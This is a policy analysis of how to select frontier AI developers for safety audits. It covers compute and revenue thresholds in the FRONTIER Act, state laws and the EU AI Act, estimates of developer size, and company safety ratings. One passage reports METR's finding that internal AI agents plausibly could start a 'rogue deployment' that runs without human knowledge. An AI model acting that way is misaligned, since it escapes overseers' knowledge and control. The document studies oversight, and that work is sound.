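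Computing power is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and several American laws set their cut-off at 10²⁶. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for this work, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that speed. At that rate, 32,000 chips would take about 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $140 million, before salaries, experiments and failed attempts. Few organisations can afford that, but it is a modest sum for the leading developers.

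Size is relevant to only part of the ranking rule. A developer with more computing power can probably build systems that could do more harm, but its size doesn't show whether it guards them well.

### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American scheme is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which six members of Congress from both parties introduced in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

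| Tier | Computing power for one model | Revenue in the past 36 months | AI development spending in the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | No minimum | No minimum | Public report on each model it deploys, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, annual audit |
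| Very large frontier developer | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company enters the lowest tier as soon as it starts to train such a model, the earliest point at which a rule of this kind could apply. The count of operations includes later training as well as the original run. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards good results, the model counts as a frontier model because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, though it would not qualify on the initial run alone.

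Spending covers the development, training, modification, security and evaluation of AI, however the company accounts for it. The definition does not list the cost of serving customers, so spending measures how much a company builds rather than how much it sells, which makes it well suited to unreleased systems.

Developers in the two upper tiers face different examinations. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with its own safety framework. A very large developer must also retain a verifier, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that followed a weak framework would pass the audit but could fail the verifier's assessment. The verifier reports at least every six months,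 and the government can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. The government can't do this for large developers, so whether an incident could trigger an audit would also depend on the developer's size.

The bill covers internal use at both upper tiers. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally. The verifier's duties explicitly cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and in an emergency the Secretary of Commerce could suspend that use at any frontier developer. But developers in the lowest tier have to publish a report only when they deploy a model, which the bill defines as making it available to a third party, so those that use a model only internally never have to publish one.

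Large developers would also have to register, and the government would publish a list of them. They would have to give their owners, offices and contacts, but not their models. The list would help an auditor identify companies of this size, but the auditor would still have to check that it had found all of each company's models. The penalty for operating without a registration, or for a false one, is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1 per cent of annual spending for a developer at the bottom of the tier. The penalty for breaching the audit duty is up to $1 million a day.

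None of this is in force. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is revising it and may go ahead without Obernolte. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

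Trahan published a summary of her revision on November 19 but has not yet published the text. Accounts of the revision mention state laws, incident reports and audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but no change to the size tiers. The tiers have changed before. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the sponsors' June draft required audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July version lowered the revenue threshold to $50 million over three years, about a thirtieth of the earlier annual rate, and added the spending test.

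### The states and the European Union

Illinois already has a law, SB 315, that requires audits of frontier AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and from January 1, 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

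The revenue figure comes from California's SB 53. The law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Amendments replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope, apart from the audits in Illinois.

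New York, unlike Illinois, probably does not require an independent audit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes that neither New York nor California requires one, and both DLA Piper and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) call Illinois the first state to require third-party audits. However, WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that a developer in New York needs a single audit when it first becomes large enough for the law to apply.

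The laws in all three states can apply to a model that its developer never sells, provided the developer is large. The framework California requires must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and large developers there must also send the state summaries of those risks. Smaller frontier developers in California must publish a report on a model only when they deploy it, as in the federal bill.

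The Illinois audits might never take place. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's revision would let state laws stand where they protect the public more than the federal one. A developer with large revenue would face an annual audit under either version. But a developer with $100 million in revenue over three years and $2 billion in spending would need an audit under the federal bill, though not under the Illinois law.

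The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act's strictest duties apply to models in this category, with no financial test. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends.

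It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that nobody outside the company ever uses. Its duties fall on companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and its definition of such a model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But while Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, allows exceptions for purely internal use, it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital can guide the reading of an article but does not create a duty by itself. So the Act probably applies before release to a model that the developer intends to sell in Europe, but not to one that the developer intends to keep for internal use.

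### A developer that spends $12 billion and sells nothing

Suppose that an independent American company, D, has spent $4 billion a year of its investors' money on AI development for three years. It has used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that its own researchers use every day. It has no product and no revenue. The table includes the laws above and one proposal. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework that Anthropic published in June would cover developers of very large models that pass either a revenue test or a spending test.

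| Rule | Size test | Does it cover D? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | 10²⁶ operations | Yes, but D owes no model report unless it deploys the model |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | 10²⁶ operations, over $50 million revenue **and** at least $1 billion spending in 36 months | No |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | 10²⁶ operations, over $5 billion revenue **and** at least $10 billion spending in 36 months | No |
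| California, New York and Illinois, duties of large developers | 10²⁶ operations, over $500 million revenue a year | No |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, model placed on the EU market | Probably not |
| Anthropic's framework | Very large models, over $500 million AI revenue **or** over $1 billion AI research spending a year | Yes |

D meets the spending threshold for the FRONTIER Act's highest tier, but neither kind of examination applies to it because it has no revenue. The government could still suspend D's work in an emergency, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have no auditor's report on D to base that finding on.

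The bill's spending test already protects start-ups and non-profit laboratories from audits they can't afford, so the revenue test isn't needed for that purpose. A company reaches the audit tier only if it has spent $1 billion in three years, and by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, an audit at their lowest level would cost less than 0.2 per cent of what such a company spends in a year. Removing the revenue test would add only heavy spenders with almost no sales, the developers about whom the public has least evidence. Anthropic's proposal has the same effect because it joins the two tests with "or". Anthropic would meet either test, so its proposal adds nothing to its own obligations and binds rivals that have yet to sell anything, but that is no reason to think the proposal wrong.

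Two details of the bill could change the result for D. The bill counts the revenue of affiliates, so a laboratory that sells nothing can still be covered if it belongs to a profitable group. For Google DeepMind, for example, the total would include revenue from Alphabet's advertising business. However, the bill defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns a laboratory directly, so the parent's revenue wouldn't count. This is probably a drafting mistake, since the usual wording covers both direct and indirect control.

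The bill also doesn't define gross revenues. If they include interest, D may have revenue. A company that kept an average of $420 million of its investors' money in the bank at 4 per cent would earn just over $50 million in three years, and D presumably held more than $420 million. It would then need an annual audit. But its revenue would still be far below the $5 billion at which a licensed verifier is required, so no verifier would examine whether its safeguards are adequate.

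D is an invented and extreme case, though Safe Superintelligence is a similar kind of company. A more common case may be a company that spends heavily for two or three years and then launches a product. It becomes a large developer on the first day of the month after its revenue passes $50 million, and has 90 days from that date to hire an auditor. By then its staff could have worked with the model for years.

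### Why computing power is becoming a weaker guide

Brundage and colleagues argue, in an appendix to their paper, that the computing power a company puts into initial training is becoming a worse proxy for what a model can do, so they measure their one-year limit for frontier developers by performance instead. Their doubt is reasonable because developers now get much of a model's ability from later training, or from letting it work longer on each problem. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model then inherits abilities that took far more computing power to produce.

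The FRONTIER Act addresses the first of these points by counting later training. Its text does not mention the computing power used to run a finished model or to generate a teacher model's answers. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for any given ability. If that requirement fell to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2029, well below both the American and European cut-offs.

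A regulator would then want to lower the threshold, but the bill authorises only increases. Yet it also requires the responsible official to set each threshold where it will cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to take gains in efficiency into account. The sponsors may have expected the leaders' training runs to grow so fast that a fixed threshold would soon cover too many companies, and that may well happen. The leading companies will probably stay above 10²⁶ however much efficiency improves, but the threshold would miss followers that reach today's dangerous abilities a few years later at a fraction of the cost.

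The performance test of Brundage and colleagues adjusts automatically because it always compares models with the current best. But outsiders can't apply it to D's unreleased model, because the test requires a score and nobody outside D has tested the model. If the best model is also unreleased, outsiders don't know when the 12 months start either. Performance is the better test for released models and computing power for unreleased ones, so a rule that covered developers who met either test would miss fewer of them than a rule that used only one.

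Some dangerous models need little computing power. A developer could train a model on biological data alone with 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and it might help someone design a pathogen. The Act excludes such a model both because it is too small and because the Act covers only foundation models, which must learn from broad data and adapt to a wide range of tasks. These limits seem right for a law, since there are too few auditors to cover every small laboratory and other laws can deal with biology. But a selector who is free to choose should use a size threshold to find developers that deserve attention, without assuming that those below it are safe.

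### Whether a shortage of assessors shuts out newcomers

Another objection is that mandatory audits favour established companies. If the law requires a licensed verifier and only a few exist, Google and OpenAI may occupy all of them, and a newcomer couldn't hire one at any price. The bill addresses part of this problem by delaying the duty to retain a verifier until a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. But after that, a developer that grows into the top tier has 90 days to find a verifier, even if none has room, and faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it fails.

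The objection that audits would burden vulnerable newcomers is weak for companies with $5 billion in revenue. It is stronger one tier down, where a young company with $60 million in revenue would compete for auditors with the largest companies in the world. The rules on independence further reduce the supply of auditors. An auditor and a developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, where most people with the right skills have worked.

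Supporters expect the market to respond. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the independent verification model, argues that licensed verifiers would compete and improve their methods, and that the government could revoke the licences of those whose work fails. The bill also lets verifiers subcontract specialised work and requires an annual report to Congress on how many verifiers there are and whether they can meet demand. But Fathom is defending its own model, and neither competition nor funding can produce qualified auditors quickly. A simple safeguard would let the government extend the deadline for a developer that has asked every qualified auditor and found none available.

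### Direct government review

Some legislators would rather have the government examine the models itself. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, says that outside testers are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In November, he and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models for 30 days, extendable by another 30. The current arrangement, under a June 2026 executive order, is voluntary.

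The NSA would have secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a private auditor could not easily match. But the review takes place before a model's release, or before deployment after a major change. D would never reach that point, so the bill would miss it, as the revenue tests do, but for a different reason. Government reviewers can also run short of time, and the bill generally lets a developer deploy its model if the government misses the deadline. In a busy month, whether a model got a proper review would depend on the backlog.

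Other proposals fit unreleased systems better. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the outline also includes independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators placed inside companies. Critics quoted in the article say the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances, and it is still only an outline. The timing of its assessments would nonetheless suit a developer like D, because they are tied to training and internal use rather than sale.

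*Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* also describes Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's plan to require AI companies to hold federal charters. Companies valued at $1 billion or more, which almost certainly include D, would need the approval of Congress. Valuation reflects what investors expect from a company as well as what it sells. However, a private company's valuation becomes known only when investors buy shares, and it can rise or fall with the stock market while the company's models stay the same.

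*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would replace size with hazard as the criterion. Government laboratories and agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Each level would have its own safeguards, and examiners inside the companies would check those safeguards. Hazard is closer than size to what a selector wants to know. But someone has to determine a model's hazard level before the rules for it can apply, and for an unreleased model that information would come first from its developer. A rule based on hazard therefore still needs a size threshold, or something like it, to decide where the examiners go first.

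### Estimating the size of a secretive developer

Size thresholds work only if a regulator can tell how large a developer is. The FRONTIER Act relies on companies to register themselves, so the regulator might never learn of one that doesn't. An auditor without legal powers has a harder task, because it has to estimate size from outside, using data centres, chips and money.

Data centres are the most visible sign of a developer's size. Epoch AI, a research group, began publishing estimates of the largest ones in 2025, using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. An outsider who knows how much electricity a site can draw can estimate the size of the model it could train, given several assumptions. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical 300-megawatt site. Its low and high values are assumptions meant to be plausible for recent chips.

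| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second for each kilowatt | 0.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Share of the site that works on one training run | 20% | 80% |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 30% | 45% |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 120 days |
| **Operations in the run** | **6.5 × 10²⁵** | **1.3 × 10²⁷** |

The high result is about 20 times the low one, and the two fall on opposite sides of 10²⁶. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the error would usually be smaller, but an outsider still couldn't say with confidence whether this developer had crossed the threshold. For a 3,000-megawatt site, even the low result would be 6.5 × 10²⁶. Outside estimates can therefore identify the largest developers fairly reliably, but they are poor evidence about developers near a threshold.

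The largest uncertainty is the share of the site that one training run uses, and knowing a company's total computing budget doesn't remove it. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024. Most of that went to research and development, but only a minority of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models. An outsider who assumed that all the money had gone into one model would have overestimated the spending on that model many times over. A developer that sells nothing is easier to judge in one respect, because none of its chips are serving customers.

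Records of chip sales can greatly overstate a developer's computing power. Lau and colleagues report that, by May 11, 2026, the US Department of Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. If Alibaba's chips were all H200s, which train models at about the same speed as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly 39 days. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, so an outsider who counted licences as deliveries would have credited Alibaba with a frontier-scale cluster it had not received.

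Chip ownership can also understate a developer's computing power, because developers can rent chips. Chinese developers, for example, could use restricted chips in overseas data centres through a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed only in November 2026. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whose models run there, and one site may serve several tenants. The data centre's owner would know, so a regulator with the power to ask cloud companies who their largest customers are would learn more by asking than from satellite images.

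A company without revenue can't spend more than it has raised and borrowed, and large investments usually become public, so outsiders can often put an upper limit on its spending. If D had raised $900 million in total and had no debts, an outsider could rule out the $1 billion tier without knowing anything about its chips. If D had raised $15 billion, it might have spent $10 billion, but the outsider couldn't tell whether it had. Some announced investments consist of promises to pay later or credit for computing power, so the headline figure can overstate how much the company has had available to spend so far.

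These estimates are rough, but they help in assessing silent developers. A developer's silence is more suspicious the more likely it is to have a powerful unreleased system, and such a system is much more likely if there is evidence that the developer controls thousands of megawatts of computing capacity and has no product to run on it. That evidence gives the selector good reason to ask what the chips are used for, even without knowing whether the developer's latest model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations or 3 × 10²⁷.

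## Selection by published safety frameworks and company ratings

A developer's size doesn't show how carefully it handles its internal models. Many leading developers have published a safety framework that sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Outside organisations score these frameworks and grade the companies behind them. Starting with the company that has the worst grade would often be a mistake, but the frameworks and ratings are useful in other ways.

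### What the frameworks promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as of December 2025. Most follow the same pattern. The company describes a harm it wants to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that harm much more likely, and tests whether its models have reached it. If a model has reached the threshold, the company promises to protect the weights better and strengthen safeguards against misuse.

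OpenAI, for example, uses two thresholds. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment and security controls during development for models that reach High. It also requires safeguards during development for those that reach Critical, even if it doesn't plan to release them.

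All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight state conditions for halting development. Seven promise to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it. Without that effort, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can look incapable of fulfilling them. The frameworks also cover different dangers. Meta's framework listed only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It had no threshold for automated AI research, perhaps the most likely reason for a company to keep a model unreleased.

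For unreleased models, it also matters when the tests take place. The table shows what seven of the companies promised.

| Developer | When it tests | Does this reach a model that never leaves the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | When a model is well ahead of the last one fully tested, or after six months of improvements | Yes, release plays no part |
| OpenAI | Before external deployment, and for internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | Yes, if it is such an agent |
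| Google DeepMind | At various points in development, with a risk assessment for the first external deployment | Some tests do, but the promised assessment comes with release |
| Meta | On a first version of the model, then further if the results warrant it | Yes, though Meta judges the risk partly by how it plans to release the model |
| Microsoft | During and after initial training, before deployment, and at least every six months | Yes |
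| Amazon | During training and before deployment | Yes, during training |
| xAI | No schedule, but limits on harmful and dishonest answers for deployed systems | No promise |

OpenAI comes closest to promising tests before internal use, because it counts the internal launch of a major agent as a deployment. Under most of the other schedules, staff could work with a model for some time before the company finishes testing it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". An auditor would want to know how much internal use the company considers extensive.

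Some of these promises are out of date. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework, whereas the comparison used version 2.2. Google DeepMind has added coverage of internal deployment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies. Anyone choosing which developers to audit therefore needs to read each framework's current version and keep the old ones.

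### How SaferAI scores the frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on risk management, scored the same twelve frameworks using the method described in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The method uses 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, sorted into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A company scores from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, with 0 meaning that its framework doesn't mention the subject. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

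Companies score higher for precise, firm commitments, such as "we will" rather than "we may consider". One criterion concerns how much harm a company would regard as unacceptable. xAI scored 50 per cent on it for specifying more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent because it wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

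Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because the standard is one that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. But a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most could score much higher by adopting provisions their competitors already have.

The companies' ranking is harder to interpret than the level of their scores. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 per cent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework. They also suggest that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. For example, a company with no model near a dangerous threshold can promise to stop at that threshold without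 giving anything up.

Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch, a rating that also counts research and model documentation, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5. The reversal at SaferAI rests on very little:

| Group of criteria | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 22% |
| Analysing risks | 27% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 20% | 27% |
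| Governance | 15% | 12% |
| **Average with equal weights** | **21.3%** | **20.5%** |
| **Average if treating risks counts double** | **21.0%** | **21.8%** |

Google DeepMind would rank above Meta for a selector who cared most about safeguards, but below it for one who cared most about governance. Google DeepMind also revised its framework during the study. The old version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, while the new one refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Changes like this lowered its scores on several criteria. The two companies were less than a point apart, so the changes may have been enough to put Meta ahead, even if neither company's models had changed.

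### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades whole companies, not only their frameworks. Its summer 2026 ratings cover nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

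| Company | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | SaferAI's framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | No framework |
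| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | No framework |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No framework |

The two ratings agree on who leads, but they aren't fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the frameworks domain, and its own panel did only the grading. Unlike SaferAI, the panel put Google DeepMind above Meta in that domain, perhaps partly because it graded later versions of some frameworks. The judges' weights probably matter too.

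Little of the index concerns unreleased systems. One of the 37 indicators deals specifically with how a company monitors and controls its models during internal use. The risk assessment domain covers each company's current flagship model, and its indicator for outside testing is about access before public release. The institute also can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. That is a serious gap for an auditor, since theft is one of the main dangers of an unreleased model. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

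### From a grade to an audit

The index is meant to put reputational pressure on companies, so it makes sense for it to count everything they do badly. Choosing which developers to audit is a narrower task, and some of what lowers a company's grade is irrelevant to it.

xAI is a good example. It came seventh, about 0.2 points behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and its grade for current harms accounts for most or all of that gap. The panel criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images, including of minors. These harms are grave, but they come from a public product, and regulators can investigate them without access to xAI's internal models. In risk assessment and safety frameworks, which bear more directly on unreleased systems, xAI did slightly better than either Chinese company.

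A company's grade can fall without the company becoming more dangerous. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), xAI scored 1.23 and Meta 1.06. A year later, xAI had dropped to 0.65 and Meta had risen to 1.32. But for the first time, xAI had not returned the survey, and the institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use. Some of xAI's fall may come from these changes. The missing survey is still worth following up, because a company that stops answering has presumably decided to stop.

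Answering the institute's questions can also make a company look worse. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how outside testing related to internal deployment. Outsiders had finished their tests only after "some period of broad internal use". The institute now sensibly advises OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it begins. But the other eight companies may do the same or worse, so OpenAI's answer is no reason to move it up the list of companies to audit.

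A low grade can also mean that little is public. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published framework. The institute gave its panel a summary of the binding rules Chinese companies work under, which cover matters such as security assessments before deployment, but it says no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks. So a selector still doesn't know whether these companies test internal models for abilities such as designing weapons.

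A company can have a relatively good grade and still pose a serious risk. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models of the four highest-graded companies. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR didn't examine the other five companies, so this isn't evidence that they are safer.

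A rating gives some evidence about the chance of a serious unaddressed risk, but almost none about how much harm it could do. Suppose a well-graded developer has a 0.05 chance of such a risk and a badly graded one has a 0.20 chance, but the first developer's internal models could do ten times as much harm. If the audits cost the same and are equally likely to succeed, the ranking rule gives the well-graded developer 2.5 times the priority, so auditing the lowest-rated developer first would be a mistake.

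Anthropic received the best grade in July, but in November the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signatories object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They include Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

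The index and the statement conflict less than they seem to. A C+ is the best of nine poor grades, and the institute writes that even the strongest companies are far from adequate. Several of its panel members also described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards self-improving AI. The index compares companies with each other, while the statement's signatories judged one company against what they think safety requires. Neither is based on an inspection of Anthropic's unreleased models. The statement highlights what Anthropic is trying to build, which matters for the harm term in the ranking rule. But the same concern applies to OpenAI, so it is a reason to examine both companies closely rather than to audit Anthropic first.

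### When a company rewrites its framework

The organisers of the statement also cited a change in version 3 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026. Under version 2.2, if a model needed better security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company committed not to train models of comparable or greater ability until it could. Version 3 removed Anthropic's commitments to pause regardless of what competitors did. According to one of the index's reviewers, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on its competitors.

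Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped such commitments. Version 2.2, which contained Anthropic's old promise, already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed a dangerous model without equivalent ones.

SaferAI's published scores are still for version 2.2, so they don't reflect the change. Even updated scores might not reflect it strongly, because an average over many criteria can hide the loss of the most important commitment. The policy on halting development is one of 65 criteria, and Anthropic scored 50 per cent on it. If that criterion had average weight and its score fell to zero, Anthropic's total would drop by less than one point. Yet one of the institute's reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety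 frameworks across the board".

The change has some merit. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its reasons at length in public, and that a company's practice can stay the same when its promises change. A company that withdraws a promise it doesn't expect to keep may also be more honest than one that leaves it in place. But the new wording is harder to audit. To check whether Anthropic had applied a condition about competitors correctly, an auditor would need to know what the competitors' strongest models can do and how well they are guarded. If those models are unreleased, the competitors hold that evidence. Conditional promises are therefore a reason to audit rivals in the same period.

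Deleting the difficult parts of its framework also makes it easier for a developer to pass a compliance audit, like the annual one in the FRONTIER Act. The auditor should at least judge each decision against the version in force when it was made. Two versions might apply to the same unreleased model if a company began training it in January 2026 and its staff began using it in March.

The timing of a change to a safety framework can be reason enough for an inquiry. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose skill at cyberattacks exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test xAI's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no published reasons for the changes, though xAI may have had good ones. An auditor with access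 could request the test results and the internal discussion of the changes, and check which came first.

### Work that companies don't publish

If a rating is used to rank actual safety, a company that scores poorly can fairly object that the rating covers only what it has published. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong internal practices and a thin framework may score below one with weak practices and a detailed framework. A rating can also be too high if a company doesn't do what its framework promises. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

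California law may make thin frameworks more common, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer "may" to "will" in the company's commitments. Changing the wording this way would lower the company's SaferAI score without making its models less safe.

Companies' public replies are less specific. After the December 2025 edition of the index, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a Google DeepMind spokesperson as saying the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". xAI sent an apparently automated response, "Legacy media lies". Six other companies did not immediately respond.

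The objection is also weaker for some companies than for others, because the institute's survey lets them describe unpublished work. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the 2026 survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. A company may be unwilling to put sensitive details in answers that the institute publishes. An auditor can offer confidentiality, so if a company says its best safety work is private, the auditor has good reason to ask to see it.

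### Using the frameworks to choose

A framework is most useful to a selector as a list of claims to check. OpenAI's framework covers internal agents, for instance, which implies that the company should have a capability report for each major one. A selector could ask for the report's date and the date staff first used the agent. Microsoft promises to reassess its models at least every six months, so it should be able to produce recent results for a model it hasn't released. A company could answer these requests quickly, and a refusal or a missing report would be better grounds for a full audit than a ten-point difference in a rating.

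Scores for individual parts of a framework can help an auditor decide what to examine. For the security measures that protect a model's weights, Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 74 per cent, Anthropic and OpenAI 40 each, Meta 10 and xAI zero. xAI had written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Its score doesn't show that its weights are easy to steal, but an auditor at xAI would have to start by finding out what those standards are. The median score for measures against loss of control, the danger most closely tied to internal agents, was 6 per cent. A selector can't use the frameworks to distinguish between the companies on that subject, and should plan to examine it at all of them.

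The ratings also help to identify developers that have not published a safety framework. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish one, and Stelling and colleagues list six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). There is more reason to question a developer that broke this promise than one that never made it. The developer may still have an unpublished framework, because companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give one to the European AI Office.

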